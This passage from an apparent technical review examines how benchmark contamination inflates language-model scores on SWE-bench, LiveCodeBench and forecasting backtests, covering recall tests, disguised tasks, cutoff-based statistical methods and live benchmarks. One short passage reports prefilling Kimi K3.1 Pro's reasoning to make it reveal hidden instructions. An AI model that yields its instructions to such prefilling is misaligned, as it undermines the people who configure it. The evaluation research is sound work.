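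Part of the 20-point gap within the same projects could come from selection. Reviewers had removed vague issues from SWE-bench Verified, and a clear issue makes the file easier to guess. But o3 still scored 63% on a sample from the original SWE-bench outside the Verified set, 13 points above its score on the newer issues. Projects also move and rename their files, so a model with outdated knowledge of Django would do worse on new issues even if it hadn't memorized any old ones. Memory of particular tasks is a likely cause of the gap, but the test can't measure how much it contributes.

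Liang and colleagues also gave models only the lines of code just before each change and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed piece exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, the highest share among eight models, and o3-mini had the lowest at 11.7%. They did not run this test on a control benchmark. Some changes are a single line that a good programmer might write the same way, so a match on a short change is weaker evidence of memorization.

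A test of longer passages required models to restore whole functions that had been cut out of a file. The score was the share of five-token runs in the answer that also appeared in the real code. Claude 4 Opus scored 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified. On newer issues from the same projects it scored 18.2%, about the same as on an unrelated code restructuring benchmark. Its higher score was therefore specific to the older tasks, not to the projects they came from.

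### Disguising the code

None of these recall tests shows how much memory helps an agent do the actual work. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, approached this by changing the appearance of SWE-bench tasks while keeping the work the same. If a model relies on familiar names and files, its score should fall when they disappear. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, makes four kinds of change:

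1. It rewords the issue. One language model writes the new version, a second checks that no requirement has gone missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
2. It renames the project's own files, classes, functions and variables. `QuerySet`, the class Django uses for database queries, splits into `Query` and `Set` and becomes `LedgerSuite`. The same replacement of `Query` by `Ledger` can then apply wherever the word occurs, so related names still look related. Names from Python and outside libraries stay as they are.
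3. It shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file, except where one has to come before another.
4. It rewrites the code around the fault in a different form that behaves the same way, including the bug.

The harness shows the agent `LedgerSuite` in place of `QuerySet`. When the agent issues a command containing `LedgerSuite`, the harness changes the name back before running it. At the end, the harness converts the agent's edits to the original names so the usual SWE-bench tests can grade them.

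A change that broke the code or accidentally fixed the bug would spoil the comparison. For the third and fourth changes, the researchers ran each altered version through the task's tests and kept it only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. For each kind of change, people also compared 100 randomly chosen altered tasks with the originals. To save computing time, the researchers shuffled and rewrote only code connected with the gold patch, so more thorough changes might have had a larger effect.

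| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Fall | Increase in actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points | 116% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points | 81% |

The Gemini figures come from the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall, so its score would probably fall less on all 500. Renaming caused most of the drop. On its own, it lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. A benchmark that only paraphrased its questions would therefore have removed little of the advantage from recall.

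The agents also had to explore much more. For the two models whose actions the researchers broke down, more than 80% of the extra steps went into listing, searching and reading files or trying out code, and the rest went into editing and testing. One agent took 37 actions to solve a Django task in its original form and 217 to reach the same patch in the disguised version. DeepSeek's model did the most extra work and lost the fewest points, so its score might have fallen further under a strict limit on steps or cost.

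Chen and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar names make code harder to work with even when the model has not seen the tasks. They used 110 tasks from the live benchmark SWE-rebench, all written after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of these tasks both with and without the disguise. It took 8% more actions on the disguised ones, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified.

This answers the objection, but the evidence is limited. The experiment covered one model, and 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes. If it had lost the same proportion here, it would have solved 14 or 15 tasks, so the result depends on four or five tasks that could have changed by chance. The newer tasks may also come from less famous projects, in which case not having the project names would affect a model's performance less. Repeating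 the test with several models on new Django issues would separate familiarity with the project from memory of its old tasks.

The objection is stronger when the changes affect what a task requires. For MaxxBench, Lo and Lo altered the requirements or starting code of 89 existing tasks. When Qin and colleagues ran the benchmark, the success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are about as large as those from SchrodingerRepo, but some of the altered tasks may be harder than the originals.

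### Why exposure is larger than inflation

Before disguising any code, Chen and colleagues measured how much the models remembered. Experts gave each model a task's identifier and a small part of the issue, then revealed more of the issue each round. They checked every reply for details missing from the prompts. Each model showed clear evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

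The scores fell by much less than 65 points. In the inflation formula, *c*(*m* − *s*), recall tests provide evidence only about *c*, the share of tasks exposed. If *c* is 65% and the whole fall in score was inflation, exposure raised the chance of solving an exposed task by an average of 9 to 17 percentage points for the three models that attempted all 500 tasks. Without exposure, they would still have solved the rest of the exposed tasks that they solved.

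Some of what a model remembers is also of little use. The weakest evidence that the experts counted was naming an affected file or function, which saves an agent some searching but doesn't repair anything. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, found that a memorized patch doesn't help when the model misjudges where the fault is and so puts the patch in the wrong place. In the search of the Stack, StarCoderBase failed some problems even though their solutions appeared ten or more times in its training data. One problem asked for the sum of *n*, *n* − 2, *n* − 4 and so on. StarCoderBase added up every whole number below *n*, apparently because it misread the question and so didn't connect it with the code it had seen.

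The drop in score when tasks are disguised is also only a rough measure of inflation. It may overstate inflation because renaming also keeps a model from using general knowledge of Django, which is a real skill. But it may also understate it, since some memories survive renaming. For example, the fix to Django's username check replaces `$` with `\Z`. Both are Python regular expression syntax, so a model that remembers the fix could apply it whatever the surrounding class is called.

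### When a model recalls nothing

A failed recall test may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 14% of the Terminal-Bench tasks while working normally. When Qin and colleagues wrote the start of its reasoning for it and asked for its instructions, the share rose to 52%. Developers can also train a model not to recite long passages it has learned.

The rule for counting a match matters just as much. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions but has more thorough tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions, but it reproduced both the question and the HumanEval+ solution in only 6.1% of cases, because it had mostly memorized the original HumanEval solutions. A tester who looked only at the 6.1% would have thought the benchmark nearly clean. Qin and colleagues state that even zero matches would not prove that the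 training data was free of the benchmark.

Running the same test on two benchmarks is more informative than a single negative result. OpenAI ran its test on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more complex tasks, and found fewer and milder cases of contamination than on SWE-bench Verified. No model produced a complete gold patch. This is good evidence that the models remember less of SWE-bench Pro, though the cases OpenAI found show that the models had seen some of it.

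A tester can better interpret the results by running the same prompts on two other sets of tasks. The first should contain well-known repairs that the model has almost certainly seen. If the prompts recover few of those, failing to recover the benchmark's patches is only weak evidence that the model doesn't remember them. The second should contain repairs published after the model's release, which it can't have seen. Any matches on this set are guesses, and their rate indicates how many of the benchmark matches could also be guesses.

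## Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Testers can try to estimate inflation, which recall tests don't measure, using only a model's scores and the date of each task. If the model does much better on tasks from before its training cutoff than on later ones, the difference may be inflation. But scores also change over time for other reasons, and those changes can be as large as the inflation testers hope to measure.

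### The drop on LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench's contest dates make this comparison easy. In 2024, Jain and colleagues had each model write ten programs per problem and calculated pass@1, the share of programs that passed all the tests. They plotted pass@1 by the month the problems appeared.

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model, released in September 2023, scored far lower on problems that the contest site LeetCode published after August 2023 than on earlier ones. GPT-4o's score fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, around its stated training cutoff. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

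The base version of DeepSeek's model fell from about 60% on LeetCode's May problems to about 0% on its September problems. Since that version had no post-training, its exposure to the May problems probably happened in pretraining and carried over to every model that DeepSeek built on it.

At that time, LiveCodeBench had 235 LeetCode problems from 13 months, or about 18 a month. A monthly score based on 18 problems has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of up to 12 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain small changes from month to month, but not a fall from 60% to 0%.

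Two comparisons count against the idea that September's problems were harder. The scores of GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models did not change drastically on the same problems. The GPT-4 Turbo version that Jain and colleagues tested had a cutoff of April 2023, before the first problem in the benchmark, so its fairly steady score suggests that the difficulty was fairly steady too. DeepSeek's model also did about equally well on older and newer problems from AtCoder, another contest site, which suggests that it was not worse at new problems in general.

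The evidence against DeepSeek's model is strong because the drop was very large and these comparisons support it. Since then, researchers have often treated a drop alone as a sign of contamination, but that is much weaker evidence.

### Questions that show no drop

Writing the questions differently can make the drop disappear. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected 20,277 mathematics and physics preprints from May 2023 to June 2025. They had OpenAI's o4-mini turn theorems from these papers into problems that take at least five steps and have one definite answer. After checks by another model and by people, 1,643 questions remained. The researchers gave them to eight models, two from each of four families.

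The models scored an average of 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers that appeared after their cutoffs (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78), whereas they should have scored lower if they had memorized the earlier papers. All eight models scored higher in physics, while in mathematics six scored higher and two lower. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results (eight models in two subjects) as independent. The models all answered the same questions, so if the later physics papers happened to produce easier ones, every model's physics score would have risen.

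The researchers then made fill-in questions from the same papers by removing five important terms from each abstract. On 400 papers, three models' scores fell by 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points after their cutoffs. With 2,000 blanks in total, the standard error of such a difference is at least 2 points, so these falls could be due to chance. On papers from an earlier benchmark, three other models' scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points, which is better evidence of a drop.

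Zhang and colleagues also had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the wording, names and test values but keeping the solution method and difficulty. For example, a problem about matching parentheses became one about matching square brackets. GPT-4o and GPT-4 both showed a drop on the original problems but no clear drop on the rewritten ones. The paper reports this result only as a chart, and only for these two models. In a similar experiment with quiz questions about news events, rewriting only reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0.

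These results may mean that the models learned from the older material but that rewriting keeps them from recognizing it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2, a model with public training data. They chose 40 preprints from that data and made one fill-in question and one generated question for each. They used influence functions, which estimate how strongly each training document affects an answer, to rank 10,000 documents that included the 40 preprints. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the fill-in questions but only 7 of the generated ones. The model had trained on the same papers in both cases, so the difference came from the form of the question.

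The other reading is that the drop is an unreliable signal because scores change over time for reasons unrelated to exposure. The average rise of 2.19 points supports this reading. Hiding exposure can remove a drop, but it can't make a model score higher on papers it has never seen than on older ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent preprints may include more trivial results, which would make the questions easier. This would be composition drift, a change in the difficulty or kind of tasks from one period to the next. If easier questions raise newer scores by two points, they can hide a two-point drop caused by exposure.

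The first reading fits the LiveCodeBench experiment better. The rewritten problems kept their dates and difficulty, so if composition drift toward harder problems had caused the original drop, the rewritten problems should have shown the same drop. The experiment therefore supports the claim that GPT-4o had seen the older problems, although a chart for two models is limited evidence.

Scores on rewritten tasks that stay flat across the cutoff are little evidence of whether a model saw the originals, and Zhang and colleagues state that they do not take the absence of a drop as proof of a clean benchmark. Flat scores may still be a sign that contamination did not inflate the results much, because a model that can't recognize the rewritten tasks gains little on them from having seen the originals.

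### A drop without exposure

The test can also fail in the other direction. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found drops on questions whose answers the models could not have seen. In a backtest, a model forecasts events that have already happened, as though it were answering at an earlier date. The researchers used 1,646 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and compared each model with the crowd's forecast:

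score = (*c* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the model's probability, *c* is the crowd's, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A positive score means the model's probability was closer to the outcome than the crowd's.

For each of five models, Zhang and Stadie kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's training cutoff, and split them by date into an older and a newer half. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester using the usual comparison would have concluded that all four were contaminated.

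Scores probably drop because a model's training data describes the world a month after its cutoff better than the world a year after, so its forecasts get worse even if the data contained none of the answers. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and a difference of only 0.017, which was not significant. When the researchers scored all five models on the short period available for MiniMax-M3, the differences ranged from 0.001 to 0.017 and none was significant, so the size of the drop had depended mostly on how much time the questions covered.

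Outdated knowledge should matter less for contest problems, which rarely depend on recent events, than for tasks in real software projects, where a model may not know the current version of a library. Composition drift affects both kinds of task. On LiveCodeBench, later contests are harder, so even a model that saw none of the problems in training would score lower on the later ones.

### What scores alone cannot settle

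Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores and dates alone can't determine inflation, however many tasks a tester uses. For each task, let *g* be the time between the cutoff and the task, negative for older tasks and positive for newer ones, and let *x* be a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the model. Then

*m*(*x*, *g*) = *m*₀(*x*, *g*) − *L*(*x*, *g*)

where *m* is the model's observed average error, *m*₀ is the error it would make using only legitimate knowledge, and *L* is the reduction in error due to leaked answers. *L* is zero after the cutoff and zero or more before it. For newer tasks, *m*₀ is therefore the same as the observed error. For older tasks, the tester sees only the difference between two unknown numbers.

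The average inflation on older tasks, which the proof calls *B*, can be anything from zero to the average of 1 − *m*. When tasks are scored as pass or fail, the error *m* is 1 minus the pass rate, so 1 − *m* is the pass rate. If a model passes 60% of the older tasks, inflation could be from 0 to 60 points. Adding tasks makes the estimate of the pass rate more precise but doesn't narrow this range.

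Suppose the same model passes 45% of newer tasks. That score is not inflated, but it doesn't show how well the model would have done on the older tasks had it not been exposed to them. Each row in the table fits the observed scores of 60% and 45%.

| Older tasks compared with newer ones | Older score without exposure | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 45% | 15 points |
| Easier by 10 points | 55% | 5 points |
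| Easier by 15 points | 60% | 0 points |
| Harder by 5 points | 40% | 20 points |

Equal scores before and after the cutoff are just as ambiguous. If a model scores 45% on both sets, its older score may not be inflated, or the older tasks may be 10 points harder and exposure to them may have raised the score by the same amount.

The range from 0 to 60 is wide because the proof assumes no limit on how much difficulty can change. A tester who is confident that the change in difficulty shifted scores by at most 5 points in either direction can conclude that the older score would be between 40% and 50% without exposure, so inflation is between 10 and 20 points. This narrower range depends entirely on the 5-point limit, so the tester has to support that limit with evidence other than the scores.

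The proof started with forecasts, but it works for any error measure with a maximum, including failure on a coding task. The pattern of inflation differs between the two, though. Suppose a model would solve a problem honestly with probability *p*₀, but reproduces a remembered solution with probability *w*. Its total chance of success is

*p* = *w* + (1 − *w*)*p*₀

and the inflation is *w*(1 − *p*₀). If *w* is one half, a problem the model would solve 90% of the time gains 5 points, while one it would solve 10% of the time gains 45. Exposure therefore inflates scores most on problems that the model would otherwise fail, and a benchmark of easy tasks can have a great deal of exposure and little inflation.

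Partial memory has a larger effect on forecasting scores than on pass-or-fail scores. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction *w* of the way from what the model would have predicted without it to the truth. Because the error is squared, the benefit is proportional to *w*(2 − *w*), so a model that moves halfway gets 75% of the maximum inflation, whereas it would get 50% on pass-or-fail tasks.

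Scoring only tasks from after the cutoff avoids the problem. Comparing scores from before and after the cutoff is useful for finding out how much exposure inflated an older score, such as one a developer has already published.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

One way to estimate inflation, called regression discontinuity, is to compare scores on tasks from just before the cutoff with scores on tasks from just after it. Difficulty and outdated knowledge usually change gradually, while exposure should stop at the cutoff. If a model's score fell by about one point a month for a year but by nine points in the month of the cutoff, about eight of those nine points would be inflation.

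The method assumes that the model's score without exposure would have changed smoothly at the cutoff. This assumption fails if the benchmark added a new contest site or a harder type of problem in the same month. The tester also needs the right cutoff date, and post-training data may expose the model to problems published after it.

Even if these assumptions hold, the jump measures inflation only for tasks close to the cutoff. Solutions to tasks released just before the cutoff had little time to spread across the web, while solutions to older tasks may appear in the training data many times. Zhang and Stadie examined results from Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch on data containing known numbers of copies of benchmark questions and answers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one copy raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies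 by 40 points. The questions tested general knowledge and reasoning, not coding, but the results show why a small jump at the cutoff does not rule out large inflation on older tasks.

To check the method, Zhang and Stadie planted leakage in a model. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 base model on the same text, mixed with invented news articles about forecasting questions. Only the first copy's articles gave the outcomes. With April 2026 as the pretend cutoff, the first copy showed a jump of 0.052 and the second a jump of 0.012. A test at a date 120 days earlier found no significant jump, so the method had detected the leakage in the right place.

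But the jump overstated the inflation. The researchers compared the two copies directly and found that the planted answers had raised the score on older questions by an average of 0.024, less than half the jump. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the model had learned to favour that answer. This did little harm on the older questions, where "no" was usually right, but it lowered the score on newer ones, and the method counted part of that drop as inflation.

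Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes kept following a remembered rule after testers had changed the task. A model could make the same mistake with code by applying an old solution to a new problem, which would lower its scores on problems from after its cutoff. Higher scores before the cutoff are evidence of contamination, but the gap may reflect lowered newer scores as well as inflated older ones.

### Subtracting a control model's drop

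A second method, difference-in-differences, uses a control model to estimate how much scores would have changed without exposure. The control model and the model under test (the target) attempt the same tasks, and the tester subtracts the control's drop in score from the target's.

The control can be a model whose cutoff lies after all the tasks. It may have seen every one of them, but nothing about its exposure should change at the target's cutoff. Suppose the scores are:

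| | Tasks before the target's cutoff | Tasks after it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Control | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

The control's drop suggests that the newer tasks are 10 points harder. The other 5 points of the target's drop are the estimated inflation, so the target's adjusted score on the older tasks is 55%. Without the control, the estimated inflation would have been 15 points.

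Subtracting the control's drop assumes that difficulty changes both models' scores by the same number of points, but the effect might be proportional. The control's older score is 1.25 times its newer one, and 1.25 times the target's newer score of 45% is about 56%, which leaves an inflation of just under 4 points. The method also assumes that the control's own exposure raises its score equally on older and newer tasks. If exposure helps it more on the older tasks, its 10-point drop includes some inflation, and subtracting the full drop understates the target's inflation.

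A model with a cutoff before the first task would avoid this second problem, but such models are often too weak to be good controls. Zhang and Stadie got estimates of 14.5 to 16.8 points when they used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the control for GPT-4o, but the older model's scores rose and fell quite differently over time (their correlation with GPT-4o's was below 0.4). A weak model may fail most hard problems regardless of their date, so its score has less room to drop. The researchers rejected these estimates for that reason.

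Chance is a further problem. With 200 problems on each side, the standard error of the target's drop is

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.45 × 0.55/200) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 points. The 95% interval for a 15-point drop therefore runs from about 5 to 25 points. Subtracting the control's drop adds a second source of error, and if the two errors were unrelated, the standard error of the result would be about 7 points. In practice they partly cancel, because both models attempt the same problems and an unusually hard batch lowers both scores.

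In four such comparisons on LiveCodeBench, with around 200 problems on each side of the cutoff, Zhang and Stadie report 95% intervals of about ±6 to ±8 points. An estimated difference of 5 points would not be distinguishable from zero. Halving the interval would take four times as many problems, or about 800 on each side, but the benchmark has only 1,055 in total. Testers could include problems dated further from the cutoff, but that leaves more room for composition drift.

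### Results from the corrected test

Zhang and Stadie combined the two methods on LiveCodeBench. They compared scores from the 160 days before each model's cutoff with those from the 160 days after, and subtracted the change in a group of models whose cutoffs they gave as 2025. The first two rows of the table use scores that LiveCodeBench had published. For the other four models, they generated and graded the answers themselves.

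| Model | Cutoff used | Estimated inflation near the cutoff | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | +9.0 points | Above zero |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | +9.5 points | Above zero |
| GPT-5 Mini | May 2024 | +0.5 points | −5.8 to +7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | July 2024 | +5.1 points | −1.3 to +11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 points | −18.5 to −5.1 |
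| Kimi K2-0905 | December 2024 | −0.2 points | −7.8 to +7.5 |

The evidence is strongest for GPT-4o. The researchers repeated the calculation with five false cutoff dates and found no significant jump at any of them. At the real cutoff, the estimated jump stayed between 8.4 and 10.0 points with shorter and longer periods, although it was significant only with periods of at least 160 days. It was 8.9 points after they adjusted for the mix of easy, medium and hard problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had a significant jump only at its own cutoff, but the same adjustment reduced its estimate to 7.9 points, with an interval that just included zero. The researchers therefore treat the Claude result only as supporting evidence.

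DeepSeek-R1 was one of the controls for GPT-4o, and Zhang and colleagues list R1's cutoff as October 2023, the same month as GPT-4o's. If that is right, R1's exposure could have ended then too, which would make it a poor control. The choice of control made little difference, as the estimate was 8.6 points with R1 alone and 9.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

Zhang and Stadie present the two older models as a check that their method can find contamination others had already documented. For GPT-4o, though, the earlier evidence from Jain and colleagues was also a drop in scores after the cutoff, on many of the same problems. The new result comes from a more careful version of the same test, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier finding.

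DeepSeek-V3-0324 is a borderline case. The estimated jump of 5.1 points at its own cutoff was not significant, but the larger jumps at April and May 2024 (7.9 and 10.3 points) were. The model may have seen many solutions to contests from that spring and fewer from the following months. The researchers do not count this as a detection, but the interval is consistent with inflation of up to 11 points. The results for GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2-0905 are also consistent with inflation of about 7 points.

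GPT-5's estimate is large and negative. Exposure before the cutoff can't produce such a result, so the scores of GPT-5 and its controls must have changed differently for some other reason. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the assumption behind the subtraction failed for this model. The resulting error of about 12 points is larger than the inflation they estimate for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A 9-point estimate is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the case that GPT-4o's scores are inflated depends on the jump appearing at its own cutoff and at none of the other dates.

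The study's only detection in a recent model was for GPT-5.5, on forecasting questions rather than LiveCodeBench. The researchers compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with archived forecasts that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 had made before anyone knew the outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger (interval 0.057 to 0.124) on questions that resolved before its December 2025 cutoff than on later ones. Only 60 questions resolved before the cutoff. Similar comparisons at dates when no model had a cutoff produced jumps of up to 0.048, so some of the 0.078 could be due to other changes.

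Relative to MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5's jump was only 0.034, which was not significant. Both comparison models have cutoffs in January 2026 and may have learned some of the same outcomes, which would shrink the difference. Zhang and Stadie call their finding a sign of contamination at the cutoff and do not use it to correct GPT-5.5's overall score.

### A time split that finds no cliff

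Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a simpler form of the test in *InteractBench*, a set of 322 contest problems in which a program must discover hidden information by sending a limited number of queries to a judge program. For each year, they averaged a model's pass@1 over all problems from that year onwards. A sharp change as the starting year moved forward could mean that the model had memorized problems from a particular period. They plotted six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found only gradual changes.

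These averages can hide the drop that the test is meant to detect, because every point except the last combines several years. Suppose a benchmark has the same number of problems from each of ten years, and a model scores 60% on each of the first nine years and 40% on the last, whose problems it has not seen. The average is 58% from the first year onward, 56% from the sixth and 50% from the ninth. Only the final point shows the full drop to 40%. If the 322 problems were spread evenly over ten years, that point would be based on about 32 problems and have a standard error of nearly 9 points.

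Separate scores for each year would make a drop easier to see, though each score would still be noisy. Changes in problem difficulty could also offset the effect of exposure, and the analysis doesn't subtract a control model's scores to account for them. Li and colleagues conclude only that no single sharp boundary in time seems to explain the scores. Their result makes a collapse like DeepSeek's in 2023 unlikely in any year with plenty of problems, but inflation of 5 or 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

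## Collecting new tasks and keeping tasks private

With old tasks, testers can only estimate a range for how much contamination inflates a score, and that range is often wide. They can avoid this problem by using tasks the model has not seen. They can collect new tasks from contests and GitHub, or keep tasks private so the answers never reach the public internet. But new tasks don't stay unseen for long, and outsiders can't check private tasks.

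### Contest problems

Contest problems are the easiest new tasks to collect because the organisers have already written and dated them, and thousands of contestants have tested their wording. To build LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues wrote programs that copy problems from LeetCode's weekly and biweekly contests, AtCoder's beginner contests and the lower divisions of Codeforces. They left out problems that had images, had several correct answers or were rated too hard for even the best models. By May 2024 they had 267 problems from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces.

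Unlike AtCoder, LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, so the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write programs that generate test inputs. Tests made this way may miss unusual cases and pass some incorrect programs.

Testers can select newer problems by date, using settings in the testing tool EvalScope, for example. But according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the newest problem in the latest public release as of July 2026 dated from April 2025. The published cutoffs of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the current Claude models are all at least 11 months later, so testers can't count any of these problems as new to those models. To stay useful for testing new models, a live benchmark needs people to keep adding tasks.

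### SWE-rebench

SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, collects software repairs. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, describe an automated pipeline for Python tasks:

1. Download about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 repositories whose licences allow broad reuse.
2. Keep the accepted ones that resolve a single issue, change the project's tests and touch no more than 15 files. About 153,400 remain.
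3. Have a language model read each project's setup files and write installation instructions. It can use error messages to correct them. This worked for at least one task in 31% of repositories.
4. Run the pull request's tests before and after the gold patch. Keep the task if it has a fail-to-pass test and the patch leaves no test failing. This leaves 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.
5. Have another model label each task for the clarity of the issue, the difficulty of the work and the fairness of the tests.

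The first version of the benchmark used 294 of these tasks, from 169 repositories.

The labels in the last step are weak. Badertdinov and colleagues trained the labelling model on the human reviews from SWE-bench Verified and checked it on 413 examples. It was right about the fairness of the tests 67% of the time and about the clarity of the issue 79% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 56% and 80% of the time, respectively.

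A later version, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 programming languages. Its pipeline narrows about 580,000 candidates to 32,079 tasks. An agent now installs each project by trial and error, and the pipeline runs every task three times to remove tests with unstable results. It keeps a task only if three language models all rate the issue as clear enough to work from.

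Nebius runs every model itself with the same simple harness and prompts, and gives each model five attempts at every task. Sharing a harness means no model can gain from having a better one, although the chosen harness may suit some models more than others. In the 2025 results, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B often failed because it got stuck on formatting errors or made up the computer's output.

In February 2026, Nebius removed the worked examples from the harness's prompt and dropped its 80-step limit, according to the leaderboard notes of SWE-rebench (2026). For some tasks, it also began to supply the names of functions that the hidden tests call, so that a correct solution would not fail for using a different name.

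SWE-rebench used to add new tasks monthly. Its February 2026 window had 57 tasks from 46 repositories. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports a switch to larger batches, with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May 2026.

### SWE-bench-Live

Microsoft's SWE-bench-Live also takes its tasks from GitHub, but it starts with well-known projects. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a starting set of 8,577 Python repositories with more than 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Requirements on activity and the share of Python code left 3,316, and a licence check left 2,609. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 of these repositories, all based on issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025.

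Setting up old software so that its tests run is the slowest part of this work. SWE-bench-Live uses an agent called RepoLaunch, which reads a project's setup files, picks a base system, installs what the project needs and runs its tests. A second agent checks the result. Old code often breaks with new libraries, so for Python the installer can access only library versions that existed when the code was written.

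In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the agent to more languages and to Windows. The table shows how many tasks remained after each filter in four of their groups. The Python figures come from an older version that had no separate step for reading test results.

| Group | Candidates | Clear issue | Software built | Test results readable | Valid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,200 | 693 | 528 | – | 100 |
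| JavaScript and TypeScript | 1,300 | 493 | 439 | 405 | 219 |
| C and C++ | 2,200 | 997 | 822 | 710 | 253 |
| Windows-specific | 600 | 322 | 227 | 182 | 65 |

Many candidates fail the final step because they have no fail-to-pass test. Li and colleagues attribute this mostly to the pull requests, since 91.5% of tasks from older, human-checked benchmarks passed the same step. Each launch costs about $1.70 in model fees. Across the six language groups other than Python, 3,320 launches produced 1,077 tasks, so each finished task cost about $5. For comparison, setting up environments by hand for SWE-Gym, an earlier benchmark, took more than 200 hours.

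Microsoft announced in the *SWE-bench-Live* project guide in September 2025 that it would add 50 checked Python tasks each month. The newest tasks in other languages date from July and August 2026. However, Microsoft froze the smaller "lite" and "verified" sets to keep leaderboard comparisons fair and cheap. The 300 lite tasks come from issues opened between October 2024 and March 2025, so they are old for current models, even though they belong to a live benchmark.

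### Lower scores under the same harness

Models score lower on SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified, even in the same harness. The first row below compares Verified with SWE-bench-Live, and the others compare Verified with SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% |
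| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

These gaps don't measure inflation, because the tasks differ in more than age. Human reviewers had removed vague and impossible tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and neither newer benchmark had a comparable review. The gold patches in SWE-bench-Live are also longer, averaging 103 lines compared with about 33 in the original SWE-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the tasks that required changing fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those that required changing more than 100 lines or three or more files.

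Most SWE-bench-Live tasks were not new to Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the release-date rule either, since the issues go back to January 2024 and Anthropic released the model in February 2025. The model's success rate stayed fairly steady from quarter to quarter, so a task's age seemed to make little difference within the benchmark. The gap between its scores on SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench Verified could come from harder tasks in SWE-bench-Live, or from much heavier exposure to the famous tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

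Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of overfitting by dividing their tasks by project. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that also appear in SWE-bench and 18.89% of the other 1,103, although the shared projects are larger. The 4-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain it. None of the 216 tasks comes from Django, which supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified.

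The comparison between the two DeepSeek versions is more suggestive. The March version scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on SWE-bench Verified but 0.6 points lower on SWE-rebench's newer tasks. An improvement in general skill should have raised both scores. However, the SWE-rebench window was small, and one pair of versions is weak evidence.

### How much fifty tasks can tell

A month's supply of new tasks gives an imprecise score. If a model solves 60% of 50 tasks in a single run, the standard error is

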